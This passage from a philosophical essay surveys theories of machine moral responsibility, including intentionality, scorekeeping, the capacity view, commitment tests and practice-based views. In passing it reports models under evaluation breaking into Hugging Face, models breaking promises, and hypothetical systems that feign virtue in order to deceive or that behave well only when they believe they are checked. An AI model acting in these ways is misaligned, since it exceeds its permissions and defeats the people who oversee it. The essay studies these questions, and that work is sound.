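The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson focuses on intentionality, the property of being directed at or about something. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes the account she developed with Thomas Powers. A speed bump and a pothole both slow cars down, but only the speed bump is directed at cars, because a designer intended it to slow them. Powers and Johnson count this as a kind of intentionality. They call artefacts "moral agents" to draw attention to their effects, but they place responsibility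 with the people who gave the artefact its purpose, above all its designers.

On this account, the assistant's reply was about Thursday's meeting because the vendor built the program to handle bookings and Dana typed in a request. The account seems right for a speed bump, which has one purpose, but it is less helpful when a system does something that neither its designers nor its users intended. Johnson's view would apply to every future machine only if no machine could ever have states that are about something independently of people's purposes.

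Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models, like thermometers, have only what philosophers call derived intentionality. A person's thoughts have intrinsic intentionality. When a woman looks into a yard and thinks that there is a dog there, her thought is about a dog whether or not anybody interprets it, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty rather than mistaken.

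According to Keshet, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has taken on, can recognise if she fails, and can own or disown what she did. This requires that her thoughts mean something to *her* and that she can regard her actions as her own. Keshet argues that models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, meet neither condition and so can't be responsible.

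*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) supports part of this argument. People can check words against their own experience of the world, while a language model works from text that people have already connected to the world. The paper concludes that the model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and practice.

But on most current theories of representation, a machine's states can be about the world too. The assistant also uses its records in a way that a thermometer doesn't use its reading. If it wrongly records the large room as free, it will offer the room to someone else. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because these roles include what happens inside the system.

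The argument is also weaker against machines that learn by seeing and moving. Keshet says models that process images and sound remain poorly grounded because text tends to dominate their output. That is a reason to doubt that those models are well grounded, but it doesn't show that no machine could be.

Others appeal to Dennett's prediction test for agency. Keshet answers that being able to predict a system by attributing beliefs to it doesn't show that those beliefs mean anything to it. Passing the test also wouldn't establish responsibility. As Hakli and Mäkelä note, Dennett thinks responsibility also requires higher-order attitudes, such as beliefs about one's own desires, and he saw little evidence of these in the robots of his day.

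### Why random sampling is not choice

A language model gives different answers to the same request, which can look like choosing. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose after Dana's request the model gives 80% to a token that starts a "yes" and 20% to one that starts a "no". Engineers can adjust these odds with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

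| Temperature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

If an engineer raises the sampling temperature from 1 to 2, the assistant refuses Dana's request more often, although its assessment of the request has not changed. Keshet concludes that sampling makes a model's output unpredictable but does not make the model its author.

This is correct, but it shows only that the choice, if there is one, doesn't happen in the sampling. The program could always take the most likely token, with no chance involved. It makes more sense to look for a choice in the calculation that produced the 80%. Perhaps the model would have given "yes" 95% if Dana had mentioned that her client used a wheelchair, and that change would not come from the sampling.

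Keshet responds that the calculation only reproduces statistical patterns, even when the model writes out its reasoning or compares several possible answers. He says his view is consistent with compatibilism, and that language models fail even the compatibilist's conditions because they don't evaluate reasons as reasons. But he infers this largely from how models learn, which does not settle what they have learned. His description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict the next token of human text and that sampling plays no part in it, but developers now also train models by having them generate answers and rewarding the better ones.

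Keshet's point about commitment is stronger. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another produce a justification for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. This fits the experiments in which models readily departed from announcements made in their name. People contradict themselves too, but a friend who points out the contradiction can usually get them to take back one of the claims. A machine with lasting memory might also take back a claim and then stick to that decision. Keshet's conclusion covers only transformers and other systems that generate output by predicting tokens and sampling, so it leaves open what a different kind of machine could do.

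### Speakers who keep score

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a "game of giving and asking for reasons", in which speakers keep track of what each is committed to and what each is entitled to claim. A commitment here is something a speaker must be ready to defend, whether or not they have made a promise.

Suppose a colleague tells Dana that the large room is free on Thursday at ten. He is now committed to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that nobody else has booked the room then. Dana may ask how he knows. If he says he checked the calendar this morning, she will probably treat him as entitled to the claim. If someone then shows her a booking for that slot made at noon, he loses that entitlement and should withdraw the claim. Brandom calls this tracking of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". He thinks it also gives words their meaning, because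 to understand a claim is to know what would justify it and what follows from it.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people talk to language models, only the people keep score. His account has three conditions:

- Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness.
- Only humans bear commitments and accountability.
- An output has standing only if humans take it up. One that nobody reads has none.

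If the assistant tells Dana that the room is free, she can judge the statement wrong, but on Fenoglio's account the assistant never committed itself to it. The people who deployed the assistant, or who relied on what it said, have to answer for the result.

Fenoglio says this holds however capable the model becomes. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and where it bears the consequences. No test of a model's behaviour can show that it is in such a position, just as no test of someone's legal knowledge can show that she is a judge. (The comparison is not Fenoglio's.) He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this position, so his argument does not rule out responsible machines altogether.

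An assistant that keeps a ledger of promises seems to be doing a small part of scorekeeping. Fenoglio would not count this as enough, and recording a promise does not by itself hold anyone to it. But if the assistant also challenged a colleague's claim that Dana gave up the room, asked for evidence, withdrew its own mistaken claims, and trusted a colleague less after repeated false reports, it would be applying standards of correctness to people. Fenoglio could reply that the assistant has no position from which to apply them, but this would make his first condition depend on the other two.

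Fenoglio's treatment of conversations between machines raises the same difficulty. Suppose two assistants negotiate over a room, and one withdraws a claim after the other disproves it. Fenoglio holds that their exchange has no communicative standing until a human takes it up. He also holds that conventions that emerge among language models count as norms only if people accept them. Brandom's account explains why a speaker needs *others* who keep score, but it does not show that those others must be human.

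Fenoglio also discusses the July 2026 incident in which models under evaluation by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that accountability stayed with people because they set the objective, the permissions and the limits. That is a good reason to hold people accountable, but it doesn't excuse the models. A company also sets an employee's objectives and permissions, and if she breaks into a competitor's office to meet a sales target, people blame her as well as the company. To excuse the models, Fenoglio needs his claim that they have no position in the practice, which the facts about who set the objective don't establish.

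That claim depends on what earns a speaker a position. Courts in the past refused to hear testimony from many enslaved people, who could still make claims, give reasons and keep promises. That ability is part of why the exclusion was unjust. Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people already took part in other human practices, whereas a language model takes part in none. But if an ability to give and assess reasons can show that a practice *ought* to admit someone, a machine's abilities could matter even before anyone admits it.

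## The view that the right capacities are enough

On the capacity view, an agent with certain abilities is responsible for how it uses them, whether it is a human, a machine or a company. Defenders of the view often start with companies. People already blame them, and they are agents that someone set up for a purpose and that have no feelings of their own.

### Blaming a company

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. The philosopher Philip Pettit cites the case as an example of a responsibility gap, and List suggests that holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap.

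Wanting someone to blame doesn't make anyone blameworthy, however. As List points out, a hurricane can do enormous damage for which no person is responsible, and nobody concludes that the hurricane is. The company must have the right capacities. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit give three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies to language models:

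- Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- Judgmental capacity: it has the understanding and the evidence to make normative judgements about its options.
- Relevant control: it has the control it needs to choose between them.

A well-run company can meet all three. It might have an ethics committee that judges what the company may do, and managers who act on its judgements. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and get reasons in reply.

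The office assistant clearly meets the first condition if it has to choose between keeping its word to Dana and giving her room to a director. It also has some of the evidence, since Dana wrote that a client is coming. It is less clear whether the assistant can judge that her reliance on the room matters, and whether that judgement would control what it does.

### From companies to machines

List argues that agency can run on biological hardware in animals, electronic hardware in robots, and social hardware in companies. He even describes a company as a kind of AI system. If companies can be fit to be held responsible, he sees no reason in principle why machines could not. Whether a particular machine qualifies is an empirical question, and in 2021 he did not claim that any existing machine was conversable.

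In one respect, a machine could be more independent than a company. A company can act only if some of its members act, whereas a machine's builders merely help to cause what it later does. List compares the builders to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

Dai doubts that language models meet the control condition. A model may represent complex moral judgements, but writing that one action is better than another is not the same as taking the better action. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly notes that a model can reason deeply in text while remaining passive in what it does. This objection is fair when applied to a chatbot answering quiz questions on moral dilemmas, but it is much weaker against an assistant that can send a booking request, because some of that assistant's outputs are actions.

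Dai's other point about control is more convincing. A model controls, at most, its individual outputs, not the wider patterns of harm that may emerge from them. Suppose the same assistant works in ten thousand offices and slightly favours directors in all of them. An assistant that sees only its own conversations could not notice and correct this bias, whereas a company with as many branches could do so by collecting figures from them.

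Philosophers also disagree about how much control is enough. *Against Coercion* holds that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough for both people and machines, and that current language models arguably show some. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard, requiring an understandable pattern of responses.

### The people inside the company

Unlike a machine, a company contains conscious people. List considers whether a company responds to moral reasons only because some of its members do. He replies that what matters is that the company responds, and that a machine would just need a different mechanism. But this assumes that another mechanism could produce the same response. An ethics committee may work only because the people on it know what suffering is like. The philosopher Stephanie Collins takes a similar view. According to Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and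 moral responsibility*, she thinks that responsibility requires a felt awareness that one will do wrong, and that companies can qualify because their members can have it.

The comparison therefore supports only part of the capacity view. It suggests that an agent can be responsible without being conscious as a whole, but it does not suggest that an agent could be responsible if none of its parts were conscious.

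The members do not simply lend the company their opinions, though. Suppose three managers of a ferry company have agreed to buy an alarm if the danger is serious, the alarm would work and the company can afford it. They vote on each point:

| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Accountant | No | Yes | Yes | No |
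| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company reasons from its own answers to the first three questions, it will buy the alarm, although every manager individually thinks it should not. List cites formal results showing that group attitudes can differ from individual ones in this way, and he concludes that responsibility for what the company does may not always fall on its members. The judgement to buy belongs only to the company, but the managers had to understand the danger before they could vote on it, so every step involved human understanding.

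Courtenage accepts that an agent need not be conscious as a whole to be responsible. If a company dumps sewage in a river, people boycott it even though they know the company itself feels nothing. They may, however, be thinking of the people who run it. His objection to the idea that machines can be responsible is about control, and it resembles Hakli and Mäkelä's. A person may still be responsible for what she does if someone merely stands ready to block her other options, like Black in Frankfurt's example, but not if someone plants a wish in her mind. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like planting the wish, because the design determines what the machine wants and how it chooses.

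Founders design companies too, so this argument could also excuse companies. Courtenage answers that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and that a company's members have wills that its design did not create. For example, directors who care about rivers can give the company environmental goals that its founders never considered. A machine's users and developers are not parts of it, so he denies that their freedom gives the machine any. He also doesn't think a machine can escape manipulation by rewriting its own code, because its original design governs how it rewrites the code.

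That last step would count against people too, since they also have to start from values that others gave them. *Can AI systems have free will?* points out that if freedom required control over everything that shaped one's character, nobody would be free. It also discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could "do no other". On its reading, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. A machine with firm values might have a choice in the same sense.

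Courtenage allows an exception for "weak" design. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy, and leave it to learn from happy people how to do so. Such a robot might have enough freedom to be responsible, though he doesn't say where the threshold lies. A language model that has learned from a vast range of human writing, and whose developers want it to be generally helpful, seems closer to this robot than to the face-recognition system he uses to illustrate strong design. If so, his argument leaves open whether such models can be responsible.

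### A taxi that does not care

List's conditions require moral judgement, but Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) try to show in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that a machine can be blameworthy without it. They argue that a machine's behaviour can show a quality of will, and that this is enough for blameworthiness in the attributability sense.

They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. Driving down a long, narrow lane at night, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It detects a man in the same position, calculates that running him over is the most efficient way to make money, and runs him over.

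If Travis is ruthless, it is hard to see why Tesber is not. Altehenger and colleagues answer the objection that Tesber is "indifferent" only metaphorically by using Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account, on which caring about something means desiring it intrinsically, not because of some further desire. On this account, an agent is blameworthy if an intrinsic desire for something bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good, explains its conduct. A taxi that spared pedestrians only because collisions are expensive would still lack the relevant intrinsic desire.

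The argument therefore needs Tesber to have intrinsic desires. Whether it does depends on what a desire is:

- On the standard functionalist theory, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about. Tesber has such a disposition towards profit.
- On the theory that Arpaly and Schroeder prefer, desires belong to a system that learns from rewards. Louis steps back at the right moment in a dance, his partner Ella smiles, and her smile strengthens the connection in him that produced the step. This response to smiles is what makes it true that Louis wants people to smile at him. Tesber wants profit in the same sense if profit reinforces its behaviour.
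- On a third theory, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. Tesber would then seem to have none, though Altehenger and colleagues say we can't rule it out until we know what feeling depends on.

The reward theory suits Tesber because Tesber is still learning. It is harder to apply to a language model whose training has ended, since rewards no longer strengthen anything in it. Such a model might still have desires under the standard theory.

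The missing desire must also explain what the agent did. We can say that crops failed because the rains did not come, but not that they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by saying that the rains could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could also easily have had a desire not to kill people, because an engineer could have put one in. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so its absence does not make them blameworthy.

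This gives Tesber's blameworthiness an odd basis. If the engineers had burned the profit goal into a chip that nobody could alter, the taxi might escape blame for the same killing, even though it would be no less ruthless. The fallback for Altehenger and colleagues is that calling toddlers and dogs blameworthy would be less troubling than it sounds, because attributability blame, as they understand it, is only judging an agent badly and disapproving of what it did. It does not involve resentment or license punishment.

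Because the claim is modest, it also withstands the objection about installed aims. If scientists had made Travis ruthless by tampering with his brain, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. The same goes for Tesber, whose programmers installed its aims. If an assistant gave up Dana's room because it cared only about pleasing directors, she could say that it literally had bad priorities. She would need a further argument to show that it deserved her resentment.

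### Following a norm and being committed to it

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) tries to show what it would take for a machine to be accountable. He thinks engineers are wrong to aim for machines that merely conform to norms. Conformity is not necessary for responsibility, because an agent can be to blame for breaking a norm. It is not sufficient either, because the act must also stand in the right relation to the agent. The corridor robots conform perfectly, but nobody praises them for it, because they can only pass on the right.

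What has to be added, in his view, is a normative commitment:

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to it | Praiseworthy | Blameworthy, unless excused |
| Not committed to it | Merely conforms | Incompetent, not accountable |

Fleig-Goldstein takes his account of commitment from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami. Someone committed to a norm must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short of it, and to try to do better. She can therefore be committed to fighting climate change while admitting she does too little. A commitment is more than a disposition to behave in a certain way, or even a disposition to acquire one, since a person may be likely to get hooked on social media without thinking she ought to.

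One might hope to find such a commitment by looking inside a machine for the belief that it ought to do something. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, partly because methods that seem to detect a model's beliefs can fail when someone merely negates the sentence. He looks for evidence in behaviour instead, using an idea from cognitive science called resource-rationality. It involves four things:

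- a goal, such as winning at chess;
- an environment in which the system pursues it;
- the system's constraints, which are any material facts about it that hold back its performance, from a small memory to a misleading sentence in its prompt;
- the strategy it uses.

A strategy is resource-rational for a system if it serves the system's goal in its environment at least as well as any other strategy available under the system's constraints. A system has an unbounded meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it stays resource-rational no matter which of its constraints change. Its capacity is bounded if it stays resource-rational when some of its constraints change but not when others do.

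For example, a chess program that can look five moves ahead may use the best rule of thumb for that depth. If an engineer then lets it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps the old rule when a better one is available, it is no longer doing its best and so fails the test. A change counts only if it makes the task easier or harder. A student who normally needs an hour for an exam and does just as well in 45 minutes has adapted, but one who does just as well on paper of a different colour has not.

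Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system has a normative commitment to a goal if and only if it has a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal, though he does not say that the two are the same thing. He argues that the capacity is necessary because a system that gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult has "at most a flimsy aspiration". He argues that it is also sufficient because a system that keeps adjusting, persists when things get harder and improves when it can is doing its best come what may, which he takes to be what having a commitment means.

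### Three vegans

Commitments vary in strength, and Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength by what it takes to break them. Rosa avoids animal products, but will eat them out of politeness, or if she is very hungry and nothing else is available. Tom refuses in both situations, but would start eating bugs if he were starving on a desert island. Uma would rather die. If B stands for the set of constraints under which each person's veganism breaks down, then

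B(Rosa) = {politeness, hunger, starvation}

B(Tom) = {starvation}

B(Uma) = { }

One agent is more strongly committed than another if its set is a proper subset of the other's, meaning that everything that breaks the stronger commitment also breaks the weaker one, and at least one thing breaks only the weaker one. So Uma is more committed than Tom, and Tom is more committed than Rosa.

The rule gives only a partial order, so it cannot rank some people against each other. Suppose one man eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid an awkward moment. Neither man's set of constraints contains the other's, so the rule does not determine who is more committed. Counting the constraints would not help, because they differ in kind and one may be much harder to withstand than another.

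A harder problem is that two people may behave identically for different reasons. Both would eat meat if they were starving, but one thinks it would be wrong even then, while the other thinks the norm against eating meat has an exception for survival. According to Fleig-Goldstein, the first has a limited commitment to an absolute norm, and the second has an absolute commitment to a limited norm. He proposes to tell them apart by making it easier for them to resist eating the meat. Training in self-control, or a drug that gave people more grit, might stop the first person from eating it, but would make no difference to the second, who was already living up to her norm.

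### What present systems are committed to

Fleig-Goldstein argues that current language models have genuine, though limited and alien, commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, OpenAI's GPT-3 would often agree and apologise, while its successor GPT-4 still answered 6. He counts GPT-4's response as a small commitment to the norms of arithmetic, and as evidence that training with rewards can produce more than a habit of pleasing people.

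His example of failure is an image generator that is asked for a room with no elephant and draws an elephant. One such mistake proves little. But some models would repeatedly apologise and draw another elephant, which suggests that they could not correct themselves at all. He notes that newer models handle such requests better. He calls the pattern of failure alien. A model may lose track of information because the information is in the middle of a long text, or do a task worse because the task is part of a larger one.

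The experiments on promises suit his method well. On this account, the two larger models that dropped promises because of what a colleague said were only weakly committed to keeping them, since such ordinary pressure could overcome that commitment. They did better under an explicit policy, which counts slightly in their favour because a committed agent does better when someone removes an obstacle.

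A weak commitment is not enough for responsibility. Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by the constraint that caused them, using the example of a driver who misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was passing dangerously at that moment, she has an excuse. If she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she was drunk and it happens twice more, she should lose her licence. Where the line falls depends mainly on whether the agent could reasonably improve. He argues that nobody has drawn such lines for the strange ways machines fail, and that a system can't be held accountable for its mistakes as long as it depends on people to catch them.

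### Committed to chess, or to something worse

Fleig-Goldstein's account implies that a chess program that adapts to every change in its time and memory would be strongly committed to winning. This seems wrong, because the program need not hold that it *ought* to win, but he accepts the result. He also accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to making toast if it ordered more bread online when it ran out, and that even a stream that finds its way around rocks might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. He says that to be accountable, a system needs strong commitments to the norms that matter in its domain, such as traffic laws for a driver.

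On this view the toaster isn't blameworthy, but a system can be persistent without having a normative commitment. A burglar who tries every window is adaptable and persistent without thinking that she ought to get in. Bilgrami's account requires a readiness for self-criticism, and it isn't obvious that adaptability provides it. Fleig-Goldstein considers a related worry about apologies. He concedes that models often answer a serious complaint with something like "That's an excellent observation", and that more meta-reflection may not fix this. But he thinks a system needs meta-reflection to recognise an error *as* an error. That seems right, though a program can recognise that a move lost the game without having any idea that a move could wrong someone.

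Agents with bad ends raise a different problem. Fleig-Goldstein imagines a system that recycles only to make people think it virtuous, so that it can mislead them later. He says it really is committed to recycling, but as part of a deeper commitment to deceit. If its conduct shows that it can't be brought to do better, he classes it as incompetent. In his view, society may then confine it or take away its privileges, but not as deserved punishment, because he doesn't think an agent can be both competent and irredeemably bad.

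Altehenger and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They say that Tesber, a combat drone whose only intrinsic desire is to kill people, shows ill will and is blameworthy for acting on it. On their view, Tesber is blameworthy because it lacks a concern that Fleig-Goldstein would require before holding it accountable. Some of this disagreement arises because they are talking about attributability and he is talking about accountability. But many people would say that a human murderer who understands morality and rejects it is clearly accountable. List and Pettit's conditions explain his accountability more easily, since he can judge that murder is wrong and can refrain from it. The same conditions would also apply to a machine that judged an act wrong and did it anyway.

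### Whether behaviour can reveal reasons

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good answers to moral questions do not show that a model has moral understanding or concern. Keshet similarly insists that commitment involves more than outward behaviour.

Fleig-Goldstein replies that his test does not rely on a system's self-reports. He argues that if we observe a system pursuing a goal through some hardship, it follows logically that the system is committed to at least that extent, and we risk error only in predicting what it will do under untested hardships. But this follows only if meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, which his critics deny.

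A better defence of behavioural tests is that they can vary reasons as well as obstacles. Suppose one woman refuses burgers for the sake of animals and another because meat disgusts her. A laboratory-grown burger that harmed no animal might tempt the first but not the second. The case of the courier who learns that children play in the closed zone works the same way, and one could test a machine with it too.

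Such tests can't rule out an agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. Fleig-Goldstein points out that we face the same doubt about people, and cites Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which lets its wearer do wrong unseen. But we can usually generalise from one person to another because people tend to fail in similar ways, and he stresses that machines fail differently.

### Whether competence makes blame fitting

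Even if a machine passed every test, there might be no way to hold it responsible. Dai notes that holding an agent responsible implies some action, such as a penalty, meant to shape its future behaviour. For a language model, it is hard to see what that action would be apart from improving the model.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about machines that can't suffer punishment. Courtenage replies that companies can't suffer either, and we punish them. But companies have money to lose and owners who mind losing it. An assistant has neither, unless someone gives it assets of its own, which List considers.

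But an agent can deserve blame even when no penalty can reach it. A tyrant who escapes punishment until he dies is no less blameworthy for it. A defender of the capacity view can say that the assistant's having nothing to lose is likewise a practical obstacle to punishing it.

The tyrant, however, could have felt remorse and answered his victims while he was alive. Altehenger and colleagues note that some philosophers think blame exists mainly to make wrongdoers feel sorry or to draw them into a moral conversation. If these philosophers are right, a competent machine would be a proper target of blame only if it could also respond in one of these ways.

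## The view that responsibility depends on social practice

According to the views described so far, whether a machine can be responsible depends on its feelings, origin or abilities. Other philosophers start with the people who blame, and ask whether it makes sense to treat a machine as responsible and what people would gain or lose by doing so. Many build on Strawson.

### Good and evil without a mind

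Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took an early step in this direction in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), where they argued for a "mind-less morality". They set three conditions for being an agent:

- Interactivity: it responds to its environment and acts on it.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

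They call such an agent a moral agent if what it does can be good or evil.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features an observer takes into account. Dana sees only the office assistant's messages and bookings. It answers her requests, reminds her of meetings unprompted, and starts to offer larger rooms after she complains twice about small ones. At her level of abstraction, it meets all three conditions. An engineer who reads the code might find a fixed instruction to offer a larger room after two complaints. At that level, the assistant does not adapt, because its rules never change. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) report in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* that Floridi and Sanders think traditional accounts describe moral agency at a level too close to the details of an adult human being.

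Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. They call an artificial agent accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, but they don't call it responsible, and they don't blame it, because it has no psychology. People can correct it instead, for example by reprogramming it. They say the same of dogs. (This is a much weaker sense of "accountable" than the one in which others can fittingly blame an agent.)

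One objection is that the three conditions don't address what people usually want to know when they ask whether a machine is a moral agent: whether it can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. A spam filter that learns from its users and discards a job offer would seem to be a moral agent on this definition.

Floridi and Sanders accept that they are expanding the definition. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) quotes them as calling this a "cost", which they think is worth accepting. They argue that the traditional definition requires a kind of access to mental states that nobody can count on, even with other people. Their definition also allows an investigation to stop at the machine when no human was the source of the harm.

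Behdadi and Munthe point out that we could keep the old definition of moral agency even though it is difficult to see into other minds. We could treat anything that behaves like a moral agent as one, as we already do with people. They add that separating wrongdoing from responsibility leaves a responsibility gap whenever the makers could not have foreseen what the machine would do.

### How a machine appears to people

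Coeckelbergh agrees that we can't base responsibility on mental states we can't observe. But he thinks Floridi and Sanders repeat the traditional mistake of assuming that we can know what is really going on inside an agent, although they describe it in terms of systems. He prefers to start from how agents appear to the people who deal with them.

Because a court can't inspect a defendant's will at the moment of the crime, it reconstructs the scene, imagines the position of the people involved, and reaches a verdict that most of society accepts. People also treat their pets as having wills. Coeckelbergh concludes that we are justified in ascribing "virtual" responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to have the capacities we suppose moral agents have. Virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame. For example, a robot might look unhappy when someone scolds it, and it would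 not matter whether it felt anything. But Coeckelbergh doubts that virtual punishment would do much good and suspects that it would make society less humane.

In 2009 he thought no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, so people should blame the users and designers. Today's assistants give reasons and apologise fluently, and may appear to many users to be moral agents. But designers choose how a machine appears. The firm that sells Dana's assistant could make it write a heartfelt apology or return an error code without changing how it handles bookings. It would be strange if that choice decided whether the assistant was responsible. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, similarly asks whether it is more reasonable to blame a machine with a jointed "arm" than a cast-iron crane.

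Coeckelbergh can answer that some perceptions are better than others, just as some reconstructions of a crime are. But one reconstruction is normally better than another because it comes closer to what the defendant did and intended. A court that convicts an innocent person has made a mistake even if everyone accepts the verdict. This suggests that appearances matter because they are evidence of something else.

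### Choosing which practices to extend

Behdadi and Munthe propose dropping the question of whether machines are moral agents. They reviewed the debate and found that its contributors use many different concepts of moral agency and often disagree less than they think. The debate also offers little help to anyone deciding how to deal with an actual machine. They would rather ask how far machines should take part in practices whose participants we normally assume are moral agents.

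The answer could differ between practices. An office might require its assistant to explain every missed booking, but leave it to a human to apologise to the client. The answer could also change over time. Behdadi and Munthe mention a proposal to treat simple machines like working dogs, which people hold to the standards they have trained them to meet. They suggest that a very advanced machine that keeps learning might be more like a child, whom people gradually treat as responsible. How far to go in treating a machine as responsible would depend on the value of its work, the danger to other people, and the effects on human relationships.

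Behdadi and Munthe recommend caution about exclusion because they think it is worse to shut out a real moral agent than to include something that is not one. They also describe a "demarcation problem", which is that there may be no test that admits all the people who belong and keeps out the machines that don't. For example, a test of how well someone can explain their reasons might exclude a man with an intellectual disability and admit a chatbot. They say they don't know how serious this problem is.

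Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, looks for ways to hold machines responsible within existing theories. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that Tigard relies on Shoemaker's idea that attributability responds to an agent's character, answerability to its judgments, and accountability to its regard for others. A machine could have one of these features without the others. If the office assistant gave way to directors week after week, that might count as something like a character trait, even if the assistant was incapable of regard for Dana.

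Tigard admits that what he describes falls short of the full responsibility we ascribe to people. He also notes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. In a reply to Champagne, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he says that AI systems are not similar enough to us to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He still thinks that human attitudes and practices come first, and that they can adapt to include machines.

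### Robots that reliably follow the rules

Gogoshin makes a bolder claim, that a robot which reliably followed moral rules would be a morally responsible agent. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A responsible agent is a fitting target of our practices of praise and blame, so we can learn what responsibility requires by looking at what those practices respond to.
2. They respond mainly to behaviour. People seldom ask why someone did the right thing, and they will praise a man for helping even if he only wanted to impress the bystanders. When they do ask wrongdoers for their reasons, they often get excuses made up afterwards.
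3. They also shape mainly behaviour. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend resents it. The next time, he may turn up just to avoid that resentment, which is not what makes breaking a promise wrong.
4. So what our practices require, and what they produce, is the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms. A robot with this capacity would be responsible too.

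Gogoshin does not think such a robot would act for moral reasons. That requires a higher level of agency, called moral autonomy, which our practices don't ensure and many adults may not reach either. Strawson once described morality at its most basic as observing the rules that make a society possible, and a rule-abiding robot could contribute to that. Gogoshin leaves it to others to determine whether engineers can build one.

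The second step is the weakest, because we can care about more than behaviour even if behaviour is usually all we have to go on. A doctor who can see only a patient's symptoms is still trying to find out about the disease. Strawson's example of someone treading on your hand suggests that we treat behaviour as evidence of whether the person acted out of contempt. Gogoshin grants that people care about motives and look into them more closely after a wrong, but says people can't reliably discover what those motives are.

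The conclusion also has awkward consequences. Gogoshin holds that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency. A career swindler would then be less responsible than an honest woman who cheats once. The corridor robots, by contrast, comply perfectly, and it isn't clear why they would not be responsible in their small domain. Gogoshin cites Susan Wolf's argument that a person incapable of cruelty can still deserve praise for being kind. But such a person presumably understands what is bad about cruelty, whereas a corridor robot doesn't understand what is bad about a collision.

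Gogoshin concedes that holding a robot responsible would leave victims dissatisfied, partly because it can't feel guilty. Gogoshin proposes that institutions compensate the victims and help wrongdoers make amends, or make amends for them. Gogoshin thinks we need such institutions anyway, because addiction, mental disorder or poverty leaves many people unable to meet the demands their victims make in blaming them.

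### What blaming a machine can achieve

Altehenger and Menges think it can make sense to blame an AI system even if it is not blameworthy. They go through the functions of blame and ask which of them it would still serve if its target were a machine.

Retribution would not be a good reason to blame current AI systems. It aims to make the guilty suffer, which Altehenger and Menges don't regard as valuable in any case. They argue that harming something requires at least causing it pain, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or making its life worse. Current AI systems probably feel no pain, and it is unclear what their interests would be. They may have desires, but there is no reason to assume that they want to avoid blame, as most people do. If a self-driving taxi wanted only profit, for example, a pedestrian swearing at it would not frustrate that desire.

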